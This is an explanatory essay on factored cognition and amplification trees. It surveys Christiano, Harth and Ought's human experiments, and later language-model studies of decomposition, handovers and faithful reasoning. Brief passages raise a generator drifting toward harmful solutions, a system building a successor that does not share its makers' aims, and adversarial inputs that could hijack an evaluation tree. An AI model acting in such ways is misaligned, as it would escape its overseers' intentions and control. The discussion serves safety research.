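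By Christiano's standard, a secure evaluator should know anything bad about a solution that the process designing it knows. When neither knows, the harm is an honest mistake. Saunders pointed out that a generator whose intelligence is slowly increased might come to favour solutions with bad side effects before it understood why they scored well. Christiano accepted that this could happen but considered such mistakes much less worrying than a deliberate search for harm. A commenter on the notes was less sure, because honest mistakes can compound, and one might be to build a successor that does not share its maker's aims.

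It is uncertain whether a question tree can provide such an evaluator. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, an exchange with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and several commenters, Christiano observed that the process evaluating a proposal can be much larger than the search that produced it. This helps the evaluator but may not be enough. Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 of the prize, argued that a tree of narrow workers can in principle carry out any computation. Somebody could therefore write an input that the tree runs like a program, even though no single worker sees enough of it to be corrupted. Showing each worker less of the input protects her, but it may also make an attack on the whole tree harder to notice.

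A secure evaluator would remove one reason for the relevance rule. A worker could propose a solution on a hunch, since the evaluator would judge the proposal, not her reasons for making it. But this helps only with proposals complete enough to judge. In 1960, even a competent evaluator would have rejected the modularity conjecture as a route to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Christiano's more direct answer to Dai's complaint that people cannot see their own heuristics was to search for new ones. Mathematicians, for example, use "elegant" as a guide to which proofs are worth pursuing. Workers who lack the concept could try many candidates and keep those that best separate successful lines of inquiry from unsuccessful ones. They would also ask what else they would infer from calling a proof elegant, to make sure the concept had no unwelcome effects. Stuhlmüller asked how they could make sure of this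 if even "proof" and "inquiry" were concepts the tree had to learn. Stuhlmüller added that it was difficult to make progress by discussing examples, because any example involves concepts people already know well.

### Answers larger than their questions

Stuhlmüller also asked what a tree would do with the command "Gyre a farbled bleg", given data from which it could learn the words. In Christiano's answer, the top worker asks what the command means, and further workers ask about the meaning of each word, the grammar, and any idioms. One of them returns a large tree of information about "gyre", covering what sort of thing gyres, what sort of thing it gyres, when people would say that gyring had happened, and why anybody might want it done. Christiano described this as including "tons of stuff most of which will be irrelevant for the query".

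The example counts against a strict reading of the relevance rule. All the questions satisfy it, since a worker can't carry out a command she doesn't understand. But an instruction to return only what is most helpful to the person who asked would cut most of the answer, and the worker who looks up "gyre" can't tell what to cut because she has only that word. Whether it matters why people gyre things depends on the rest of the command, which other workers are still looking up. If she guesses wrong, her parent won't know that anything is missing.

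When workers can pass pointers to each other's work, as in the strong form of HCH, the parent can receive the whole structure of a large answer and open only the parts she needs, so the unused parts waste only the effort of producing them. However, even the useless parts of Christiano's answer are about "gyre", so the example supports giving generous answers to relevant questions but does not show that a tree should ask questions with no stated use.

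### Obstructions and the Ramanujan question

Christiano wanted prize entries to argue, at least informally, that no tree could manage insight, not just that a tree would struggle with it. They were to do this by considering natural ways to fix a problem and explaining why they all fail. Christiano had defined the claim more exactly in earlier work on amplification. A policy is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and 𝒜 is a class of policies that people can run efficiently. Amplifying a policy A means using it many times, with human help, to produce a better policy A⁺. An obstruction divides 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces one that matches any policy in 𝓗. Repeating the process doesn't help, because each round starts from a policy in 𝓛 and never reaches 𝓗.

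Christiano gave an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn its value for a string is to read her the string, one bit per second, and ask. If the amplification procedure lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, nobody can find out the value for a string of 86,401 bits. Extra copies of her don't help, because the function is random and its values on shorter strings reveal nothing about the longer one.

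How much this matters depends on what f contains. Christiano did not mind losing random bits, since others would do just as well. Losing information about how to make accurate predictions would be serious, because a system that had it could outcompete one that didn't. The heuristics behind creative insight would be this second kind of information. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano credited Dai with a tight argument of this kind. A person may have a skill that works only when her brain receives the same sort of input as when she learned it, so breaking the task into small questions loses the skill, and the tree has to relearn it from scratch.

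Christiano accepted this but did not think it settled the matter. The tree could still succeed if people who had never acquired the skill could use the available data to work out how to do the task. Dai's parity rule, for instance, is not an obstruction, since any worker can count the 1s in t. An obstruction would have to be a skill that a tree could neither extract from a person nor rebuild.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan may have had such a skill. He was famous for results that seemed to come to him suddenly, through a style of reasoning unfamiliar to the mathematicians around him. In a separate online discussion, one participant asked whether HCH, the idealised tree of copies of one human, could learn everything known to an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Explicit steps were clearly good enough to check his results, since later mathematicians had confirmed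 most of them, but the participant saw no reason to think that such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to those results.

Christiano had assumed, for some purposes, that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N, it would need a budget of only kN, where k is a constant, to have all the knowledge contained in the computation. A participant in the discussion questioned whether k was constant. HCH could carry out each step of the prover's work without understanding any of it, but to gain the prover's knowledge it would have to find out how the prover worked and why its methods succeeded. This might require new theory, for example about how to reason when uncertain about mathematical facts, and the budget needed might grow faster than any polynomial in N.

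Another commenter suggested a weaker test for some uses, in which HCH would treat as suspect any computation it could not understand within kN steps. This might be a sensible safety measure, but it would exclude the Ramanujan-like prover along with the dangerous computations.

Other participants doubted that Ramanujan's thinking was so mysterious. In one well-known story, he heard a puzzle about house numbers and knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, a number written as a chain of nested fractions. The puzzle concerns a street numbered from 1 to n. It asks for a house x such that the numbers below x have the same sum as the numbers above it. House 6 in a street of eight is one solution, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and 7 + 8 both make 15. In general the condition is x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to

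(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. They were a major theme of Ramanujan's work, so he may simply have recognised the problem.

In another story, Ramanujan remarks from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, found that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him.

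If Berndt is right, the steps existed and somebody could in principle have turned them into questions, but a relevance-filtered tree might still have left them out. Ramanujan recorded the fact about 1729, for example, years before he had any occasion to use it. The stories also show that quick recognition can depend on thousands of hours of earlier practice, which a worker with 15 minutes and one question does not have.

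### Knowledge that no single worker holds

Yudkowsky pressed this difficulty by imagining workers who know only arithmetic and live for one day, long enough for each to learn algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks that depends on calculus. He expected that they could do it only by mechanically operating a larger program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not carry over to it. Christiano had posed a similar problem, which he called hard, about people who had never encountered calculus and had a day each to write a good textbook on general relativity.

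One commenter thought it plausible that large teams of scientists working for a week each could match any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match even one who worked for a week. A week is long enough to absorb what others have found and add to it, while in ten minutes each person could handle only a fragment, so the knowledge would have to stay spread across the group. Christiano asked which operations on knowledge a group could not perform if the knowledge was divided this way. He thought that anything people could state formally, including calculus, could be distributed fairly easily.

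Another commenter objected that search often has "wide state", meaning that a good searcher uses what she remembers of where she has been and what she concluded there to decide where to go next. A worker in a question tree doesn't know what workers in other branches have found. Christiano replied that she could get the same information by running the whole other branch again as a subquestion. This would be extremely wasteful, but the full tree only defines what the model should learn, and nobody has to run all of it. The reply is incomplete for stepping stones, because the worker must know which branch to run again. If she has no idea that a finding about school hours bears on her forecast of bus traffic, she won't ask for it.

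Christiano regarded much of this as an empirical question. In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as parts of a machine they did not understand. Christiano hoped for good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions but said the progress was "much slower than I had hoped".

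## One hour per worker: how earlier answers shape later questions

A worker in a question tree needs to think of good questions as well as answer them, and Rafael Harth argues that she has too little time to learn how. Harth wrote a series of online posts on factored cognition, which means splitting hard intellectual work into many small, mostly independent tasks. Harth tentatively concludes that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent unless it tried every possibility.

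Harth compares a worker at the top of such a tree, who has one hour and can consult copies of herself, with a single person who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. If the lone thinker would achieve far more, the tree must be missing something. Decomposition can't explain the difference, because people split problems whenever they think. For example, someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in her head works out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Rigidity can't explain it either, because both the worker and the lone thinker ask one question at a time and can base it on everything they have learned so far.

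### The alternating problem

The lone thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times in a century. The worker gets better answers, because a whole subtree works on each question, but she has time for only a few switches in her hour. Harth calls this the alternating problem.

People often find a good question by way of earlier answers. Someone who wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes might assume that there are finitely many and look for a contradiction. After a while, she might realise that she could instead take any finite set of primes and construct a prime outside it, which is equivalent and less confusing. Harth's own series began with the question "what are questions about?", which led to a post on that subject. Another early post dealt with dependency graphs. Neither topic was a good subproblem, but Harth would not have found that out without writing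 the posts.

The alternating problem makes the relevance rule stricter in practice. A worker can explain how a question would help only if she understands the problem well enough, so a question that fails the rule at the start of her hour might pass after ten answers. A lone thinker who followed the same rule for a century would be able to justify many questions that the worker never could.

### What the growth model assumes

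In Harth's simple model of the argument, each question q has a difficulty d(q), and a worker solves it once her progress y reaches d(q). The model also needs an assumption about how much one subanswer adds to y.

Harth uses examples to reject the assumption that each subquestion adds a fixed fraction c of the difficulty, which would make about 1/c subquestions enough for any problem, however hard. A student who has to write 1/(a + bi) in the form x + yi is almost done once she asks how to make the denominator real, but someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes gets almost nowhere by asking for the smallest proven gap between primes.

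Harth prefers to assume that a subanswer adds a fraction of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. If f(t) is progress after t questions and f(0) = 1, then

f(t) = f(t − 1) + c·f(t − 1), so f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

With c = 0.1, a worker who asks 20 questions multiplies her progress by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. A lone thinker who spends only seconds on each question might gain a thousandth as much from each, so c = 0.0001. After a million questions, she has multiplied her progress by 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number.

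Almost all of this gap comes from the assumption of exponential growth, as two other assumptions with the same values of c show.

| Each answer adds c times | Worker after 20 questions | Lone thinker after 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| current progress | 6.7 | about e¹⁰⁰ |
| the square root of current progress | about 4 | about 2,600 |
| the starting progress | 3 | 101 |

The last row is also much more favorable to trees than it looks. If every answer adds the same amount regardless of earlier answers, the order of the questions doesn't matter, and a million workers can ask a million questions at once. Under exponential growth, the thinker needs each answer before she can ask the next question, so extra workers don't help.

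Harth supports the exponential version with invented examples and introspection, and calls it an approximation because real progress comes in jumps. The factor of a thousand is also a guess. With that value, the lone thinker overtakes the worker after about 19,000 questions. If she gained only a hundred-thousandth as much per question as the worker does, a million questions would multiply her progress by 2.7, and she would still be behind.

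The model also gives Harth a reason to expect a ceiling. Up to some difficulty, a worker who receives perfect subanswers can produce a perfect answer, so by induction the whole tree can too. Above that difficulty, she can't build the necessary understanding in an hour even if every subanswer is perfect, and adding more levels to the tree doesn't change this.

A worker could get round the ceiling by writing down everything she has figured out near the end of her hour and asking an assistant to carry on. A commenter on one of Harth's earlier posts considered this a legitimate way to divide a problem, though probably an inefficient one, and the relevance rule allows it because the request is obviously useful. In Harth's model, if half of a worker's progress survives each handover, each worker multiplies progress by about 3.4, and a chain of 83 workers matches the lone thinker. If reading the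 notes also takes half the hour, each worker has time for only ten questions and multiplies progress by 1.3, so the chain needs 385 workers. If reading takes the whole hour, the chain makes no progress.

### The translation problem

Harth's other objection, the translation problem, concerns how much is preserved when one worker hands over to another. Workers can communicate only through text. If a subtree spends 1,000 hours on a question, the worker who asked it reads the answer without having done the 1,000 hours of thinking herself.

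Harth had argued earlier that solving a subproblem differs from making general progress in how much one has to report. A chess player who asks whether a bishop move is good may need only three words for the answer. If she instead studies the position for an hour, she comes away with many ideas about many moves, which she probably can't summarise briefly. Trees suit solving subproblems. They are also bad at passing on skills that people learn from many examples, because a worker has no time to go through the examples and a description can't replace them.

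The loss that matters most for stepping stones occurs when an answer is more important to the root question than to the question directly above it. Suppose the root question is whether a bridge will be safe in 2050. One worker is estimating the cost of repainting it, and she asks an assistant how thick the steel is. The assistant finds it is four millimetres thinner than the drawings show. This hardly changes the price of paint, so the worker returns a price, and the top worker never hears about the steel. As with the school hours in the transit tree, the question satisfied the relevance rule, but this time the tree lost the answer itself rather than a by-product. Harth gives an example from the series itself, where an idealised form of debate became a central concept, though Harth believes it began as a footnote.

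Harth thinks strong HCH helps with this kind of missing context, but not with the other difficulties. Steve Byrnes made a related objection in a comment on the series. He pictures the mind as a vast number of small routines that stay inactive until a relevant situation comes up. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines activate when there is an exception, such as file paths. Similarly, someone in a team meeting may sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success, and then speak up. In factored cognition, according to Byrnes, each person presents a report and leaves, so she is gone by the time her knowledge is needed.

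In the meeting, the person who holds the information notices that it is relevant, but a worker in a question tree can't interrupt, even in strong HCH, so the person asking has to notice the relevance. Byrnes was only "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition, and Harth replied that the problem might still have a solution.

### Questions about which question to ask

A worker who doesn't know what to ask can ask her assistants for suggestions. For example, if she is choosing a Christmas present, she could first ask, "What subquestion should I ask to make progress on this?" The relevance rule permits this question because it is a request for a clue.

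Harth replies that nothing guarantees that the tree can answer such a question. If people find good questions only by alternating between asking and answering, then finding the perfect question should be about as hard as solving the problem. A worker also can't ask for suggestions just once. Halfway through, she needs to ask what question should come next, and she has to include everything she has learned so far. In Harth's experience, getting stuck is more a matter of having no new angle on a problem than of having a subproblem that is too hard, so if people could always find the next useful question with limited effort, nobody would get stuck.

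This is a good argument against expecting perfect questions, but a worker may only need better questions than she would have thought of herself. Her assistants could each try a different line of questions for an hour and report whether it made progress. Harth excludes trees that work by trying everything, because the aim was to see whether decomposition makes problems simpler. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, saw no reason to exclude them. Iterated amplification is supposed to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. This would take 99 rounds if training copied each stage perfectly, and Shah guessed that imperfect training might take 100 times as many. He did not expect such a tree to reason the way one person does.

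Even so, 10³⁰ workers are only enough to try every sequence of ten questions from a list of 1,000. To go much further, the tree would have to drop unpromising sequences early, which requires a way to measure the progress of unfinished sequences. A deceptive objective could then mislead the search, just as the fitness score misled the robots in the maze.

Ought tested a version of the question about questions with people in 2019. In its experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was giving an honest answer about a music review. Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge always ask the experts which procedure she should use to decide, and then follow it. Ought considered this and several other strategies promising, but none seemed sufficient on its own. It had hoped participants would discover good ways to ask questions by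 playing to win. They found a few useful tactics, but many were specific to the experiment's rules and to music reviews, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought had already tested handovers in 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and code. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had not seen the problem. A relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could check.

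The players started 40 problems and solved four, working for 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, so the relay probably spent about as much time on many of these problems as a single person would have needed, without solving them. But Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and the players had little practice. The players also spread their work unevenly, and only 25 of the 40 problems reached more than five people.

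Some chains came close. Thirteen attempts at one problem produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress over almost seven hours but missed a mistake in one line of code. To find it, a later player would have had to understand both the problem and a long program, and ten minutes was not enough time to do that.

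A participant who commented on the write-up remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times spending the whole turn reading it. The participant felt most useful when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began to mark which notes others could skip, and in at least one document they proposed spending some turns entirely on tidying up. Goldhaber advised people designing such strategies to think first about what each part will return to whoever asked for it.

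The relay had no relevance rule. Every player saw the root question and could spend her turn however she liked, but the time limit still favoured components. A player can finish a test for prime numbers in ten minutes, but to try a new approach she first has to find out what others have tried. Dropping the rule therefore won't produce much exploration if workers have no time for it. Longer notes may not help either. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people passed on ways of using a tool but could tell the next person only a limited amount. When they tried to pass on a theory of why something worked, the next person sometimes did worse. The researchers speculated that the theory made people stop experimenting too early.

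### Judging arguments one step at a time

In Ought's early experiments with actual question trees, the problem was instead the enormous amount of work needed to split any interesting task. In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to evaluating them, which is often easier, but the trees still grew. In the worst case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the root question.

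In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) therefore used small trees that its staff had prepared. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations, while a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the tree. Ought limited how much they read rather than how long they took, allowing at most 400 characters of supporting material and 200 of rebuttal. It accepted a claim as true only if the judges accepted every step.

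The main analysis used 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the larger trees, which had about four steps each, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That made 69% of the verdicts correct, compared with 65% for trees that consisted of a claim and quotations, but Ought did not establish that the difference was real. Ought also chose how to combine the judgments after seeing the data, and another reasonable method reduced the accuracy of the larger trees to 59%.

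The errors illustrate the translation problem. A stricter rule for combining judgments would have led the judges to accept fewer false claims, but in eight of the nine they wrongly accepted under one setting, they had overlooked missing evidence. A rebuttal could contain only quotations, so the second expert could not simply point out the gap. In six of the twelve true claims that the judges wrongly rejected, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. One review described a woman's bad days at such length and with such sympathy that the whole passage was clearly praise, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

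Neither experiment varied the relevance rule. The relay didn't use it, and the judges of the film arguments didn't choose any questions. The results therefore suggest how much short turns and short messages hurt performance, but they can't show how much the rule adds to that harm.

### Harth's prediction and the end of Ought's experiments

Based on this argument, Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not use a structure like strong HCH to demonstrate anything roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook, if each participant was new to the material and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the series, Harth would have put the probability at 50% to 60%.

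Nothing on LessWrong's *Ought* page describes such a demonstration, so the prediction appears to have been right. But Ought also stopped trying, moving from experiments with people to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. In *AMA Ought*, a 2022 question session, someone asked whether anybody was still researching factored cognition. Ought first said it wasn't sure about anyone outside Elicit, but then named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. It also explained how Elicit might check whether a study was double-blind, by splitting the question until a small model only had to detect whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. Every question in such a tree is a component, and the designers know in advance roughly what the questions will be.

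Shah considered the prediction a weak test. Shah didn't expect a few people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without further tricks, and doubted that Ought expected it either. Ought had discussed ways to get larger trees from early on, such as automating the splitting or storing answers for reuse. In Shah's view, Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, not tasks where failure would show that factored cognition can't work. Harth suggested that, on this view, amplification could succeed even if nobody ever managed the demonstration, and Shah agreed. The relay's four solved problems out of 40 therefore give reason to doubt small groups with short turns, but much less reason to doubt trees with 10³⁰ workers.

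### Language models with short contexts

Language models have since made larger experiments practical. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that separate agents, each handling a minimal step, completed a very long task without a mistake, using voting to remove errors. But the paper notes that the method still needs to be extended to tasks with an unknown number of steps or with steps of different types. A worker facing a new mathematical problem doesn't know how many steps it will take or what type they will be.

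Harth's ceiling also looks different in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and that a model can solve it this way while keeping exponentially less in view than it would need in a single context. The proof doesn't give a worker a way to find that decomposition, and Harth thinks finding it may be most of the work.

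Recent training results suggest that finding a good decomposition is a separate skill. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), language models don't naturally tend to split up long material well. Trial and error was too weak to teach them with a modest amount of training, so the researchers trained them on examples of a good strategy. *Hermes* (2026) lets an agent start subagents with fresh contexts and decide what they should do, including whether to try a different approach. Capable models benefited, but these decisions can be difficult for smaller ones. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) did use reinforcement learning to teach agents when to delegate and how to specify useful subtasks. If training can improve the choice of questions, a worker doesn't have to learn the skill within her hour, but she still can't foresee what the answers will suggest.

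The evidence on handovers is mixed. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the end of each chunk, the system deleted everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000. The model could reason for up to 24,000 tokens, and on competition mathematics it matched or beat a model trained with all 24,000 available at once. Larger models could often work like this without special training. A series of workers with short memories can therefore lose very little on such problems, but here half of each chunk's working space was filled with text copied word for word from the previous chunk.

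*Handoff Debt* (2026) finds that when coding agents take over unfinished work, missing context causes some to do extra work and others to fail. Structured notes helped most after the first agent had tested something, because the code alone doesn't show what that agent tried, what failed and how it responded. An agent can also trust its predecessor's interpretation too much.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) comes closest to the case of a stepping stone. One agent played eight lives of a game-like task and kept its whole history. In a relay, eight agents played one life each and inherited only a 300-character note. After eight lives, the relay had reached the single agent's level after about four. Depending on the model, the notes lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent could gain from its history. Some rules become visible only after several lives, and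 by then the earlier evidence was no longer in the notes. When each new agent received the complete record, it did as well as the agent that had played all eight lives. A question tree could also pass on complete records, but reading them would soon take up a worker's whole hour.

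## Language models that answer side questions first

A side question is one whose answer does not become part of the answer to the root question. A language model can write and answer one in seconds, so the time limits that held back Ought's participants matter much less. Two papers from 2023 reported that the models of the time solved more problems when they answered a side question first. On some tasks, a later experiment got the same benefit or more from unrelated questions about photosynthesis, so the earlier gains may not be evidence that side questions act as stepping stones.

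### Recalling a similar problem or asking a more general one

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models invent and solve related problems before the one they were given. One example comes from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. Six crew members receive three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. They instructed the model to first recall "three examples of math problems that are relevant to the initial problem" and solve them. GPT-3.5 wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container without putting them back. It then used the same method to calculate the probability for the meals as 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

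GPT-3.5 was more accurate when it invented examples than with the usual alternative, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 37.3% on MATH, from 75.8% to 77.8% on GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), and from 44.8% to 57.6% on puzzles about the order of events. Yasunaga and colleagues also read the examples for 50 problems that the models had solved and 50 that they had not. The examples were relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems, but also for 28 of the unsolved ones. The models solved the other 15 even though their examples were irrelevant or contained wrong solutions.

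In *Take a Step Back*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) had a language model ask a more general question before answering the original one. For example, when asked what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold, the model first names the principle involved, PV = nRT, and then works out that the pressure falls to a quarter of its original value. This method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L from 66.4% to 73.2% on high-school physics and from 70.9% to 81.8% on chemistry.

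The largest gain was on questions such as which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The model first asked about her education history, and the system searched for text that would answer both questions. Accuracy rose from 41.5% to 68.7%. Searching with the original question alone raised it to 57.4%, so adding the general question accounts for about 11 of the 27 points. With GPT-4, the method beat chain of thought by only 1.6 points in physics and 0.3 in chemistry.

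The relevance rule permits both methods because the answer has an intended use before the model generates the question. Zheng and colleagues contrast their method with decomposition, which turns one question into several, whereas one general question can serve many specific ones. For instance, Steve Jobs's employment history covers where he worked in both 1990 and 2000. In a question tree, such an answer could help workers in several branches if they had access to it.

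### Relevant examples against random ones

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested in *Relevant or Random* whether the relevance of the invented examples mattered. They changed a few words in Yasunaga and colleagues' prompt so that GPT-3.5 invented either relevant problems or one of four irrelevant kinds. For GSM8K and MATH, they drew three random samples of 500 problems each. They also used five tasks on logic, the order of events and word sorting from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

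| Examples the model invented | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the problem | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "Not applicable" to the problem | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, any other type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random, biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples did worst on both sets of mathematics problems. The model had followed its instructions, since relevant examples on GSM8K scored 0.54 for similarity to the problem and biology examples scored 0.06. The gap on GSM8K appeared in all three samples and with two Llama models. The gap was smaller on MATH, where relevant examples did very slightly better than biology examples in one sample.

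On the other five tasks, relevant examples had the best average, though they did not give the best result on every task. Relevance seemed to matter most for the order of events, where relevant examples gave 60.0% and examples of any other type gave 44.3%. But biology examples gave 57.1% on the same task, so unrelated content did not always do much harm.

Qin and colleagues concluded that the key factor in the mathematics results was the accuracy of the examples rather than their relevance. A problem that resembles a hard problem is often hard too, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. They checked 50 examples of each kind for MATH by hand and found that the model had correctly solved 62% of the relevant ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems. They then put the examples into the prompt with answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. With these answers, the model's accuracy on GSM8K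 was between 75.2% and 75.6% for relevant, "not applicable" and random mathematics examples.

Qin and colleagues' results on MATH fit this conclusion less well. When GPT-4 answered the examples, accuracy was 44.4% with relevant examples, 41.2% with "not applicable" ones and 40.0% with random mathematics. Relevance therefore seems to help on harder problems once the examples are correct, although GPT-4's solutions to similar problems may also have shown the weaker model a better method. The model did not depend heavily on correct answers, since accuracy fell by between 1 and 3.6 points when they replaced the examples' answers with random numbers.

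The experiment also had no condition without examples, because Yasunaga and colleagues had already made that comparison. It therefore can't show whether the biology examples raised the mathematics scores or the similar problems lowered them. Yasunaga and colleagues' score of 75.8% on GSM8K without examples is close to the scores with irrelevant ones, which suggests that the similar problems lowered the scores. However, they used different test problems and may have used a different version of the model.

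A gain from answering a side question thus does not show that its content was a stepping stone. An experimenter would have to replace the content with something unrelated and find that the gain disappears. But the result isn't strong evidence against stepping stones either. Someone who knows school mathematics can solve a GSM8K problem in a few obvious steps, so there is little need for a stepping stone.

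### Writing an example and reading one

If the content of the examples explains so little, some of the benefit may come from writing them. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using an invented example problem. In one, the model wrote the example and then solved the given problem in the same response. In the other, the model was given an invented example in the prompt. The main tests did not let the models reason step by step. On MATH, GPT-4o scored 33.3% without an example, 37.9% when it wrote one and 32.6% when it only read one. All five models did best when they wrote the example themselves, although GPT-4.1 kept most of its gain on MATH when it only read one.

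The quality of the examples does not fully explain this difference. When GPT-4o read the examples it had written in the more successful condition, it scored 33.7% on MATH, almost the same as with no examples. On GSM8K, it kept about half the gain. In another test, a Llama model wrote 50 random letters instead of a problem, and its GSM8K score rose from 32.7% to 33.8%. Writing a related problem raised it to 35.2%. The gain from the random letters is only about 15 problems out of 1,319, so it may be chance.

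A worker in a question tree who receives an answer from an assistant is like the models that only read an example. If the results carry over to her, delegating a side question would lose much of its benefit. She might do better to work through it herself, though that would take some of her limited time.

One test also gives some support to the relevance rule's requirement of a stated use. When the Llama model explained why it had created its example, its score rose from 35.2% to 45.5%, a far larger gain than the example alone had produced. But the model could not otherwise reason in writing, so the explanation may have helped mainly by giving it a chance to do so.

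### Subquestions in separate contexts

In these prompting methods, the model usually has the original question in its context while it writes the side question. An amplification tree separates the two questions. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), working mostly at the AI company Anthropic, measured the effect of this separation in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

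To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed. It answers each subquestion in a new context that leaves out the original question and the other subquestions. Given the two answers, 1996 and 2004, it either writes more subquestions or gives its final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its subquestions in one context.

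| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake entered the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last two rows concern faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model keeps its answer after someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning, it may not have relied on that reasoning. If it adopts the user's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Another test cut the reasoning short, and there too the model relied on more of its reasoning when it used separate contexts.

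The two right-hand columns show that isolation, compared with only writing subquestions, reduces accuracy by 3.8 points and makes the model far less likely to follow the user's suggestion. But most of the sensitivity to mistakes comes from the question format, since the version with one context already has it. The user's suggestion still has some influence under isolation, perhaps because the model sees it when choosing the subquestions and when combining the answers.

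These results support Stuhlmüller's argument that separating the steps helps to make written reasoning complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. But it also lowered accuracy. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning. Chain of thought added 6.3 points, and isolating the steps lost about two thirds of that gain. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and sometimes repeated them without fixing them.

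Radhakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that the model often began with an introductory question about the general topic, and that later subquestions sometimes used the answer. Subquestions answered in separate contexts can therefore provide clues as well as components of the final answer. But they did not measure how often these introductory questions helped, and each question had an obvious link to the topic.

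### Harm from irrelevant context

Besides taking computation to produce, an irrelevant answer can make a model's reasoning less accurate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, added one to fifteen irrelevant statements to arithmetic word problems. On five-step problems, the share in which Grok 3 Beta got every step right fell from 43% to 19%, and for GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. The accuracy of final answers fell less.

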